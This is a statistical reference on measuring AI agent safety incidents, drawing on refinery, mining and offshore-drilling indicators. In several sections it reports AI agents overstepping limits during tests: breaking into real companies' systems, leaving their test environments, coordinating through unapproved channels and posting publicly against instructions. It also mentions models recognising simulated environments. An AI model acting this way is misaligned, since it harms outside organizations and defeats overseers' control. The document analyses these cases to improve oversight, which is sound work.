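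Anthropic has twice restarted work in stages. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for faults, and returned each one to use only after fixing it. By the end of August, it had resumed most of the training it paused after the July incidents but kept some high-risk environments closed. This approach lets safe work continue, but it depends on sorting the environments correctly. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. A second reviewer could recheck a random sample of dismissed items before each restart, since a wrongly dismissed fault will never show up as overdue.

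## Turning counts into rates

The overdue share accounts for the length of the list, but a count of breaches doesn't account for how much work the agents did. To compare two counts, a developer has to divide each by exposure, the amount of activity during which an event could have happened.

The American Petroleum Institute's formula divides the event count by hours worked, which grow roughly with a refinery's size, but an AI developer can run ten times as many agents without hiring anyone.

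Suppose a developer's 1,000 employees work 2 million hours a year. Its agents go from 100,000 runs in one year to a million in the next, and its Tier 2 events rise from 10 to 50. The rate per 200,000 staff hours rises from 1 to 5, while the rate per 100,000 runs falls from 10 to 5. Both are correct, because there were five times as many events but an average run was half as likely to produce one. Developers should therefore publish the event count alongside any rate.

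### Runs, agent-hours, tool calls or computing

A developer could turn counts into rates by dividing them by a measure of its agents' activity, such as agent-hours or tool calls. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour, and a tool call is a single agent action.

| Denominator | What a low rate rewards | How a developer could inflate it | When activity grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | Few events per employee | Include staff who have nothing to do with agents | Barely changes, so the rate rises about tenfold even if agents behave as before |
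| Runs | Few events per task | Split tasks into short runs or add trivial ones | Grows tenfold with ten times as many tasks, but not if each task takes ten times as long |
| Agent-hours | Few events per hour of work | Leave agents idling | Grows with more or longer tasks, but not with faster agents |
| Tool calls | Few events per action | Break one action into many small calls | Grows with more, longer or faster work |
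| Computing used | Few events per unit of computing | Use a larger model than the task needs | Usually grows, but also changes with model size and efficiency |

A rate per run is easy to understand, but runs vary enormously in length. Anthropic says the runs behind its hacking-test incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Each of them counts the same as a one-minute run. As agents take on longer tasks, the rate per run could rise even if they are no more likely to cross a boundary in any given hour.

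The number of tool calls is the closest measure of opportunities for a breach, but it is also the easiest to inflate, because an agent can read a file in one call or in a hundred. The amount of computing used is the weakest of the agent measures, because a developer that made its model twice as efficient would double its event rate per unit of computing even if its agents did the same things as before.

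Runs are probably the best main denominator, because testers already report results by run and a developer can define a run as one assigned task, including the work of any helper agents. Reporting agent-hours as well helps readers notice if the developer starts splitting each task into ten, since its runs would increase tenfold while its agent-hours stayed about the same.

The denominator should exclude activity that could not have produced an event, such as chats in which the model has no tools. It should include tests, even supposedly sealed ones, but tests should have their own rate.

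### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's report of 30 July 2026 contains both numbers needed for a rate, the three incidents and the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed:

3 ÷ 141,006 × 100,000 = 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs

A count of three depends heavily on luck, and the same tests could easily have produced one incident or six. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average number of events is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

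P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of averages that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a count of three, the exact method gives 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would be just as rare. Dividing both ends by 141,006 gives about 0.44 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs, a 14-fold range.

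The rate also depends on whether we count incidents or runs. The three incidents involved six runs, which is 4.3 per 100,000. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, whose web address matched the name of the test's made-up target. Those four runs are hardly independent, so incidents are the better unit here.

The interval accounts for chance but not for undetected incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic did not give the size of that set. If it was small, the rate becomes about 2.8 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.8 to 7.3.

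Anthropic next searched 481 million transcripts, which puts the rate for the four incidents at 0.0008 per 100,000. That is roughly 2,600 times lower than the first rate, even though the count includes all the earlier incidents plus one more. The wider search took in many transcripts in which a model had little chance of reaching an outside company. Only 9.2 million, about 2%, showed enough signs of internet access to go to a second stage of review. A company could therefore make its rate look better just by widening the search.

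Even 141,006 may be too large a denominator. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a faulty setup had left internet access open. Anthropic has not published how many of the runs were of that kind, but if the number were a hypothetical 10,000, the three incidents would amount to 30 per 100,000 runs.

### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of its 122 test runs, or 8.2%. An interval suited to percentages, the Wilson interval, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. Compared run for run with Anthropic's six in 141,006, the British rate is about 1,900 times higher, and the intervals are nowhere near each other. But the two can't be ranked, because the tests differed in ways that no interval allows for. The details of the British tests come from AISI's *Incident Report*:

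| | Anthropic's review | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Many hacking tests | One hacking challenge, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look unsolvable within the rules |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the incident runs, where the prompt told models they had none | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters off in the incident runs, and no live monitoring that caught them | Misuse filters off, but general security monitoring raised an alert and staff stopped all runs within an hour |
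| What counted | Unauthorized access to an organization's systems | Any out-of-scope action aimed at real people or organizations |

The last row alone is reason enough not to rank these figures. AISI counted attempts and says the most serious ones failed, so its count might be zero or close to it under Anthropic's narrower definition.

The overall 8.2% also hides large differences between models. AISI ran seven, and its figures imply that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs:

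| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had tested Mythos 5 half as often, its overall rate would have been much lower. The rate also depends on where a run starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic later replayed the most serious run from a chosen point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% is a rate per replay, and the replays started when an attack was already likely, so it doesn't contradict the 21%.

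The British interval of 4.5% to 14.4% is also too narrow, because the runs influenced one another and ten linked runs contain less information than ten independent ones. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI says the 19 unauthorized actions were not separate incidents.

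### How many events a trend needs

Suppose a developer improves its safeguards and wants to show that its event rate has halved. A common standard is a test with 80% power at the 5% level. Such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real halving and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none.

If exposure is the same before and after the improvement, an unchanged rate would put about half of all events in each period. A halved rate would put only a third of them in the second period. The total number of events needed to tell these apart is approximately

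N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) ÷ (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68

Splitting this two to one and rounding up gives 46 events before the improvement and 23 after. An exact test needs a few more. The same formula shows how the requirement changes with the size of the improvement:

| Real fall in the rate | Events before | Events after | Years of earlier records needed at two events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
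| 25% | 219 | 164 | 110 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 | 23 |
| 75% | 16 | 4 | 8 |

To show that a change had halved its Tier 1 events, a developer that averages two a year would need 23 years of records before the change and 23 after it, so it can't demonstrate improvement from Tier 1 alone. A year with no events is little evidence of improvement, since the same developer would have one about every seven years by chance. Deterioration is almost as hard to show. With equal exposure, the count would have to rise from two in one year to ten in the next for a standard test to rule out chance.

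Anthropic's record has the same limits. If its next 141,006 comparable runs produced no incidents, the upper end of the 95% interval would still be 2.6 per 100,000, above the original rate of 2.1. The next runs won't be comparable, because Anthropic now requires hacking tests to run without internet access by default and requires a check of this setup before every evaluation. A lower rate would therefore be good evidence about the new test environments but weak evidence that the models behave better.

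Deliberate tests can show a change in behavior much sooner, because the behavior is common in them. In Anthropic's faulty hacking task, which had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. About 20 runs of each model are enough to detect a difference that large. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

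### Random changes in construction injury rates

Companies in industries with far more events than AI development also read too much into small changes. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. Clients use TRIR to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers.

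Ten construction companies gave researchers 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked. The researchers fitted several statistical models to each company's past injury rates and kept the one that fitted best. They used repeated resampling and simulation to check how well past rates predicted later ones. They concluded that changes in the rate were 96 to 98% random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate predicted later rates reasonably well. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

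"Random" here means that earlier rates did not predict the changes. Injuries still have causes, and a model with data on equipment or training might predict them better. The finding about deaths is less certain because deaths are so rare that their rates have the same small-number problem.

The reported size of the dataset is also implausible. The researchers report 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years, which would require about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies. The true figure may be in billions, which would mean a believable 109,000 workers. The peer-reviewed version, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021), repeats the number. A mistake in the total would not necessarily affect the monthly rates, but it is a reason to want an independent check of the data.

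The case for reporting intervals holds without that dataset. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and one with 24 in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. A direct test finds no significant difference between them, although the first rate is almost twice the second. Their intervals are 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19. To report a rate of 1.00 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working full time for a year.

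AI developers should use an exact method to calculate intervals, though, rather than the paper's approximation. Hallowell and colleagues describe their approximation as within 1% of more exact methods, but for a single event it puts the lower end of the interval at 0.18, while the exact method gives 0.03. The gap hardly matters for a builder with hundreds of injuries, but it does for a developer with one or two Tier 1 events.

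The paper also assumes that injuries are independent and that the risk is roughly constant over time. These assumptions are less realistic for agents, since one faulty setting can expose thousands of runs at once and a new model can change the risk abruptly.

### An invented quarterly report

The report below is for an invented developer and uses the illustrative tiers and measures from earlier sections. The brackets contain exact 95% intervals.

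| Measure | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Agent-hours | 600,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Tier 1 events | 1 | 0 |
| Tier 1 events per 100,000 runs | 0.25 (0.01 to 1.4) | 0 (0 to 0.5) |
| Tier 2 events | 6 | 9 |
| Tier 2 events per 100,000 runs | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.3) | 1.1 (0.5 to 2.1) |
| Tier 3 events | 40 | 90 |
| Tier 3 events per 100,000 runs | 10.0 (7.1 to 13.6) | 11.3 (9.0 to 13.8) |
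| Tier 4: actions reviewed within seven days, worst environment | 96% | 71% |
| Tier 4: planted violations caught | 92 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Tier 4: high-risk fixes past their original due date | 2 | 5 |
| Tier 4: age of the oldest open item | 120 days | 212 days |

The board should not accept the fall to zero Tier 1 events or the 25% drop in the Tier 2 rate as evidence of improvement. At the second quarter's Tier 1 rate, which is based on a single event, 800,000 runs would produce two events on average, but a quarter with none would still happen about one time in seven.

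The Tier 2 change is even less informative. The third quarter had twice as many runs, so an unchanged rate would split the 15 events into about 5 and 10, close to the actual 6 and 9. The board can still conclude that the developer had more Tier 2 events to deal with in the third quarter.

The Tier 3 rate rose slightly per run but fell from 6.7 to 3.8 per 100,000 agent-hours. If the events were independent, the fall is too large to attribute to chance. It might mean that agents tend to cause trouble early in a run, so longer runs add hours but few events. It might also mean that the developer missed more events, because review coverage fell sharply in one environment. The board could ask for the Tier 3 rate in only the environments where coverage held steady.

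The Tier 4 results are the firmest in the report. The catch rate shows no real change, since a difference of one in 100 could easily be chance. But the coverage figure counts every action in that environment, so it is less uncertain than a figure based on a few rare events. At 71%, it is far below the illustrative limit of 95%, so no new runs can start in that environment until reviews catch up. The oldest open item aged by 92 days, the full quarter, so nobody closed it. The board can ask who owns that item and the five late high-risk fixes, and which launches depend on them.

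## Testing whether the early indicators predict serious events

A board that stops new runs because review coverage has fallen to 71% is assuming that gaps in monitoring lead to serious breaches. The process industries make a similar assumption about their lower tiers. Wahid Azizi, a process safety specialist, wrote in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2016) that more frequent minor events might mean a serious one is imminent. He gave no data for this, and little exists.

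### Heinrich's accident triangle

The assumption goes back to Herbert Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. After analyzing about 50,000 incidents, Heinrich proposed that for each major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. Drawn with the major injury on top, these numbers form a triangle. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) notes that his original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio.

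Minor events can outnumber major ones without causing or predicting them. The main criticism of the triangle is that minor events help predict major ones only where both involve the same hazard and the same barriers. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) cites safety researcher Andrew Hale's view that many commentators misread the triangle by treating minor accidents as precursors of major ones.

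The Texas City refinery's injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average, but its losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to Hopkins. The releases involved the same hazard as the explosion, while most of the injuries probably didn't. But this is one refinery, picked because it exploded, and others may have had rising releases without a disaster.

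The largest tests come from US mines. Yorio and Moore used records from more than 25,000 mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether injuries and near misses predicted a death at the same mine a year later. They did. More severe injuries were stronger predictors, as the triangle implies, but that pattern depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity.

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the exercise with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. They counted 413 fatal events, meaning years in which a mine had at least one death:

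| Each additional event in one year | Change in the odds of a fatal event the next year |
|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | No significant effect |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 2% higher |
| Other reportable injury | 4% higher |
| Near miss | 3% higher |

Ten additional near misses would raise the odds of a fatal event by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). A mine that started with a 1% chance would then have about a 1.3% chance. That difference could help a regulator decide which of several thousand mines to inspect, but it is a poor way to predict whether a particular mine will have a fatal event.

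The link may also be partly an artifact, because the model adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. An underground coal mine probably has more near misses and more deaths than a gravel pit every year. The researchers also didn't check whether roof falls predicted deaths from roof falls, which would have tested the main criticism directly. They found that reported near misses were 67% higher in the year after a fatal event, perhaps because people had started reporting a larger share of them.

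### What the process industries have tested

Hopkins divided indicators into three types: measures of safety activity, failures that staff find during tests, and failures in normal operation. He considered failures in normal operation the best indicator, provided they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. When a control fails in use, the plant is one barrier closer to an accident. A company should rely on test results or measures of safety activity only if such failures are too rare.

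This is an argument from the Swiss cheese model, and Hopkins offered no statistical test of it. He wrote that doing better on such indicators "must enhance process safety." Later reviewers were less confident. Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues concluded in *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (2016) that nobody had found a "silver bullet" indicator. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues wrote in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (2019) that if leading and lagging indicators really differ, they should be logically connected, and that nobody had demonstrated such a connection.

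Both sides are partly right. Repairing a sticking valve removes a hazard whether or not stuck valves predict explosions in a dataset. But Hopkins's "must" is too strong for measures of activity, because a plant can hold more safety meetings without becoming safer.

A review for Norway's petroleum regulator covered 174 documents published from 2009 onwards. It found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of major accidents, according to JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*. No published study appears to correlate Tier 3 or Tier 4 counts with later Tier 1 and Tier 2 events.

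The closest substitutes are surveys of safety climate, which is what employees think of their employer's safety policies and practices. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (*Leading and lagging*, 2010) surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one manufacturer and compared their answers with each site's incidents in the years before and after the survey. Sites where staff rated routine housekeeping higher tended to have fewer moderately serious environmental releases the following year (a correlation of −0.42, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Sites where staff said problems were promptly corrected also tended to have fewer (−0.29).

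The researchers correlated 12 survey questions with four grades of environmental incident in the following year, giving 48 correlations. Three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The housekeeping result remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the one on prompt correction does not. The question closest to a count of overdue fixes, which asked about preventing large backlogs, was significantly related only to releases in the year before the survey. The most serious incidents were too rare to analyze.

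The evidence from offshore platforms is somewhat better. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet, 2011) compared a safety climate survey of 2,188 workers with oil and gas leaks on 28 installations. Installations with worse scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues analyzed eight surveys from 2001 to 2015, with 49,500 respondents, and found "some support" for using factors like safety climate to predict leaks and spills.

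In both the 62-site study and the 28-installation study, safety climate scores were related to earlier incidents as well as later ones, so poor scores may partly reflect what staff had just experienced. *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne et al., 2023) reports that most research on climate and injuries uses only events from before the survey. Such research can't show whether survey scores predict later injuries.

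### The Safety Board's criticisms in 2012

At a public hearing in Houston in July 2012, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board assessed ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754, a standard it had requested. The board had voted 2 to 1 to rate the industry's response acceptable but unfinished. Its director of recommendations described the problems in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012).

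Gomez objected mainly that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events are too rare to be useful at many sites. A statistician working for the Board estimated that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and roughly 80% of US refineries had fewer than 1,000 workers. With so few events, a site could reliably detect a change in its rate only if the rate at least doubled. Gomez also objected that Tiers 3 and 4 had no standard definitions, so nobody could compare them between sites. He wanted the next revision to use data to test how well different indicators predict.

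The American Petroleum Institute defended flexible definitions for Tiers 3 and 4, arguing that plants need different barriers. It also pointed to rapid adoption, since companies with 91% of US refining capacity had reported their 2011 data to it. It said some companies were including Tier 3 events in their trend analyses, and it expected to reopen the standard once it had two full years of data. Adoption is evidence that companies find the indicators useful, but not that a bad Tier 3 figure precedes a Tier 1 event.

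The evidence is limited because a single site has too few serious events to test its own early indicators, and pooling data from many sites requires the common definitions that the Institute rejected. An AI developer can avoid part of this problem by using one set of definitions for all its models and test environments.

### Whether earlier events pointed to the July 2026 breach

Several earlier events at OpenAI look like warnings of the Hugging Face breach. Besides the two file uploads, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one that works on a task for an extended period, after it posted publicly against instructions. The table compares these events with the breach:

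| Earlier event | What it had in common with the breach | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 upload | A model under test acted on the internet without permission | One model, and no break-in |
| April 2026 upload | Agents used an unapproved channel to work together | They shared their own files and broke into nothing |
| Public posting by the long-horizon model | A model acted outside the company against its instructions | Posting publicly requires no break-in |
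| Message board and internet access, May to July 2026 | Agents coordinated through an internal service and got out of their test environment | They had not yet broken into another company |

Only the events of May to July clearly involved the same barriers. They revealed a gap that agents could use again, and OpenAI had weeks to close it. The uploads and the public posting show a willingness to ignore limits, which is relevant but much less specific. Pausing one model also leaves any gap in the network boundary open to the next model.

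An event can be used to predict later ones only after somebody notices it. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had observed the disclosed cases within the past year. It is unclear from this whether anyone at the company knew of the October upload early enough to treat it as a warning.

Hindsight makes all these events look more telling than they were. The Indian Express described the uploads in September, after the breach had given readers a reason to look for a pattern, and OpenAI had chosen which cases to publish. To judge the uploads as predictors, we would need to know how many similar events led nowhere and how many breaches had no such event before them. An invented developer with 200 projects might have these figures:

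| | Serious breach within six months | No serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with an unapproved upload | 2 | 38 |
| Projects without one | 2 | 158 |

Here, 5% of the projects with an upload had a breach, compared with 1.25% of those without one. An upload is therefore a warning sign, although 38 of the 40 projects with one had no breach. If eight of the 160 projects without an upload had been breached instead of two, the rate would be 5% in both groups, and uploads would not help predict breaches. Someone who looked only at the breached projects with an earlier upload could not tell these two situations apart.

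OpenAI has not published such figures, and the tens of thousands of incidents reportedly under investigation in September 2026 are too mixed to derive them from.

Hopkins distinguishes between events that can be charted as indicators and unusual events that should be investigated as warnings. Before the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, the plant had a cold-temperature incident that was too unusual to chart, but the company should have treated it as a warning and investigated it. The agents' message board was the same kind of warning, and OpenAI didn't need a validated statistic to act on it.

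### A test that an indicator could fail

A developer could find out whether its indicators predict breaches by choosing them before it knows the results. An analyst who tries 30 useless indicators after a breach will find one or two that fit by chance. The procedure below is an illustration written for this reference:

1. Write down each indicator, how to calculate it, which later events it should predict and over what period. Give a dated copy to an outside reviewer.
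2. Record the indicators for each new model before wide internal use begins.
3. Count Tier 1 and Tier 2 events over the next six months, using staff who haven't seen the scores.
4. After several models, check whether those with worse scores had higher breach rates.

Suppose five models produce these invented results:

| Model, in order of release | Misbehavior in a fixed test | Later Tier 1 and Tier 2 events per 100,000 runs |
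|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5 |
| B | 2% | 1.1 |
| C | 4% | 0.9 |
| D | 5% | 1.6 |
| E | 8% | 2.4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Only B and C are out of order, each by one place, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. A random ordering would do at least this well about 4% of the time. With three models, a perfect ranking would happen by chance one time in six. A developer therefore needs at least four or five models, with enough events for each to estimate its rates reliably.

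The order in which the models were released predicts the breaches exactly as well as the test does. Newer models may have had more breaches because they were more capable or had more access. A useful indicator has to predict breaches better than simple baselines such as release order and the previous model's breach rate. Comparing test environments that run the same model would also help, since release order can't explain differences between them.

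Acting on the indicators makes them harder to validate. If a bad score leads engineers to repair a filter and no breach follows, the score will look like a false alarm. The developer should therefore log every repair that a score prompted.

A developer can also check whether the scores of individual barriers predict their failures. After each breach, a reviewer looks up how the failed barrier had scored beforehand. If the scores had no predictive value, about a quarter of the failures would involve barriers in the worst-scoring quarter. Seven or more out of ten failures would involve those barriers by chance less than once in 200 times. Heavily used barriers have more opportunities to fail, so the reviewer should compare barriers that face similar numbers of demands.

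### When the model changes

A mine's rock and much of its equipment stay the same from year to year, so last year's near misses are some guide to this year's risk. An AI developer, however, may replace its model within months. The new model may try things the old one never did, or behave well in a fixed test because it recognizes the test.

The British government tests show how large the error could be. Across six of the seven models, one of 79 runs involved unauthorized activity. Someone who used that record to predict the results for the seventh, Mythos 5, would have expected none or one such run out of 43, but there were nine.

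Measures of barriers probably carry over from one model to the next better than measures of behavior, because an unrepaired network filter has the same hole whichever model is running. A more capable model may still find holes that earlier ones missed. When a developer changes models, it can run the old and new ones in the same environments for a few weeks and compare their scores. If the new model behaves very differently, the developer should start a new record for it instead of extending the old trend.

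Until a developer has results from several models, a bad indicator reading is a good reason to inspect a safety barrier, but a good reading is weak evidence that the barrier can be relaxed. Offshore drilling has a similar problem. *A framework for developing leading indicators for offshore drillwell blowout incidents* (2016) argues that a low rate of gas kicks, which are surges of gas into a well, does not help predict whether a later kick will cause a blowout.

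Inspections can be worthwhile even if most warnings are not followed by a serious breach. If one unapproved upload in 50 comes before a serious breach, and each inspection takes two engineer-days, the developer spends 100 engineer-days for each chance to prevent one. That is a small amount of work compared with the harm from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, provided the inspection looks for the gap that the agent used. After an unapproved upload, engineers should check every environment that relies on the same network filter, including those where no agent has misbehaved.

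## How safety indicators are gamed, and what makes gaming harder

If a bad reading can stop a training run, people who want the run to continue have a reason to avoid bad readings. Personal-injury rates create a similar incentive. American employers have tracked them for decades, and a low rate can reduce insurance premiums and help win contracts.

### Injuries missing from the record

US employers must log a work injury that needs more than first aid. A company can therefore keep an injury off its log by making sure the worker gets only first aid, whether or not that is enough. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that avoided an entry in the log but was inadequate for the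 injury. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that first aid was enough.

Fifty-three percent of the practitioners had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47% had felt it from workers, who may fear being disciplined or losing their team a safety prize.

Researchers estimate how many injuries go unrecorded by comparing two records of the same workplaces. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* cites a study that matched individual cases in six states. The federal injury survey, which relies on employers' logs, missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost work time, and the states' compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 were in neither. Some of these gaps have innocent causes, such as claims that arrive after the survey year has closed.

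Under-reporting can also reverse a comparison between companies. Probst and colleagues, cited in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, found that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported in organizations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% in those with a good climate. If one company of each kind had 100 eligible injuries, the first would report 19 and the second 53, so the company with the poor climate would look almost three times safer. These percentages may not apply elsewhere. A systematic review, *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, found that under-reporting is common but that its measured level depends on the method.

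It is less clear that safety prizes cause under-reporting. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found only two studies of this, one on rewards for low injury rates and one on rewards for safe behavior. Neither found an effect, but both relied on what workers said about reporting. Several experts told GAO that rewards for low rates may discourage reports, especially when a whole team loses its prize over one injury. The 2009 survey offers some support. Among practitioners who felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of incentive programs at those workplaces, compared with 41% of those who felt none. This correlation may reflect other differences between workplaces with and without such programs.

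### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Executives were touring the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its low injury rate, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016). Insurance Journal (2012) reported that they had also come to commend the crew for zero lost-time incidents.

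The executives may have been reading accurate figures, but they mistakenly treated injuries as a guide to the risk of blowouts. Three years earlier, the Baker Panel had found BP making much the same mistake at its refineries.

Measures closer to the hazard were missing or empty. BP's 2009 indicator report for the Gulf had rows for overdue inspections and for assessments of major-accident risk, but no numbers in them. It had no row for kicks, the surges into a well that can lead to a blowout. The Deepwater Horizon had a kick on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, and the crew was slow to respond. BP's rules required an entry in its incident system, but nobody made one, and the BP team leader responsible for the rig said he had not known about the requirement. A near miss can therefore go uncounted without anyone trying to hide it.

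Transocean required every worker to submit a safety observation card each day, so it collected plenty of them. But crew members told the Board that some people hesitated to write cards because a bad one could get a colleague disciplined or fired, and that rig meetings focused on how many cards came in. The card count looked healthy but indicated little about the danger of a blowout. In September 2009, Transocean's president had complained that the company's leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics."

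### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

Transocean's 2011 proxy statement claimed "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" for 2010. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, asked the company to give a fuller basis for the claim, as the August reply from Transocean (2011) shows. A second letter in November, also from Transocean (2011), provided the figures:

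| Measure | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Potential severity rate | 34.0 | 41.5 | 35.4 |

Transocean's injury rate improved every year while deaths rose. The nine people who died in 2010 were its employees on the Deepwater Horizon, where two workers from other companies also died.

Safety determined 25% of the target bonus for Transocean's senior executives, split equally between an injury rate and a severity rate. The injury rate narrowly missed its target and earned 95.2%, while the severity rate beat its target and earned 134.8%, so the formula gave 115% for safety in a year with nine deaths. Because of the deaths, the board's pay committee cut the injury half to zero, which left 67.4% for safety. Executives received 44.8% of their total target bonus, with about 17 of those points coming from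 safety. After an outcry, they said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families (Dittrick, in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

A recordable injury rate gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's severity rate gave 30 points to an incident that could have killed someone, but the fleet's incidents that year added up to 7,133 points. Even if the company had scored each of the 11 deaths separately, they would have made up less than 5% of the total.

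There is little sign that Transocean manipulated its numbers. It had set the formula in advance, and in 2009 it had stopped giving credit for mitigating factors when rating severity, which made its numbers look worse. The company chose a poor measure, and its bonus plan then paid people for doing well on it.

Misreading and manipulation need different remedies. A better indicator corrects a misreading, but people can manipulate even a good indicator. If Transocean had paid its crews for responding quickly to kicks, some might have recorded kicks as starting later than they did.

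### Seven routes for an AI developer

An AI developer controls its logs, definitions and test schedule, so it has more ways to make its numbers look better than an employer that keeps an injury log. The methods below are risks, but no published case appears to show a developer deliberately using one to improve a safety indicator. The examples are invented and use this reference's illustrative criteria.

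| Route | Example | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a breach a test artifact | An agent breaks into a real company during a hacking test, and staff file it as a test result | Exclusions for testing rise, but the amount of testing does not |
| Watching less | The monitor stops reading one environment | The breach count and review coverage fall together |
| Splitting or merging events | An agent gains access to 120 private records, and staff log two Tier 2 events of 60 records each instead of one Tier 1 event | Several events share a run and a victim, or one event covers unrelated victims |
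| Moving a threshold | The lowest cost that counts as Tier 2 rises from $2,500 to $10,000 | The count falls on the day of the change, but a recount under the old rule does not |
| Adding easy runs to the denominator | The developer adds thousands of one-minute runs with almost no chance of a breach | Runs grow much faster than agent-hours |
| Closing actions on paper | Staff mark a network filter as repaired before anyone has tested it | Closures bunch just before deadlines, and later tests find the same weakness |
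| Delaying discovery | Managers postpone a search of old transcripts until after a launch or share sale | Detections cluster just after the launch or sale, and many of the events are months old |

Each step can look reasonable, but several together can change a rate beyond recognition. Suppose a developer has found 12 Tier 2 events in 400,000 runs:

| Cumulative changes | Tier 2 events | Runs | Events per 100,000 runs |
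|---|---|---|---|
| Honest count | 12 | 400,000 | 3.0 |
| Call two events test artifacts | 10 | 400,000 | 2.5 |
| Merge four events into one | 7 | 400,000 | 1.8 |
| Raise the cost threshold, which removes one | 6 | 400,000 | 1.5 |
| Review 60% of activity instead of 90% | 4 | 400,000 | 1.0 |
| Add 400,000 easy runs | 4 | 800,000 | 0.5 |

The rate falls to a sixth of its original level even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. This can happen without any single manager planning it. One team might merge related events to tidy a database while another cuts monitoring to save money.

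All seven signs also have innocent explanations. Detections may cluster after a launch because more people are using the model, and closures may cluster before a deadline because people often finish work just before it is due. Anyone who notices a sign should therefore check the underlying records before alleging misconduct.

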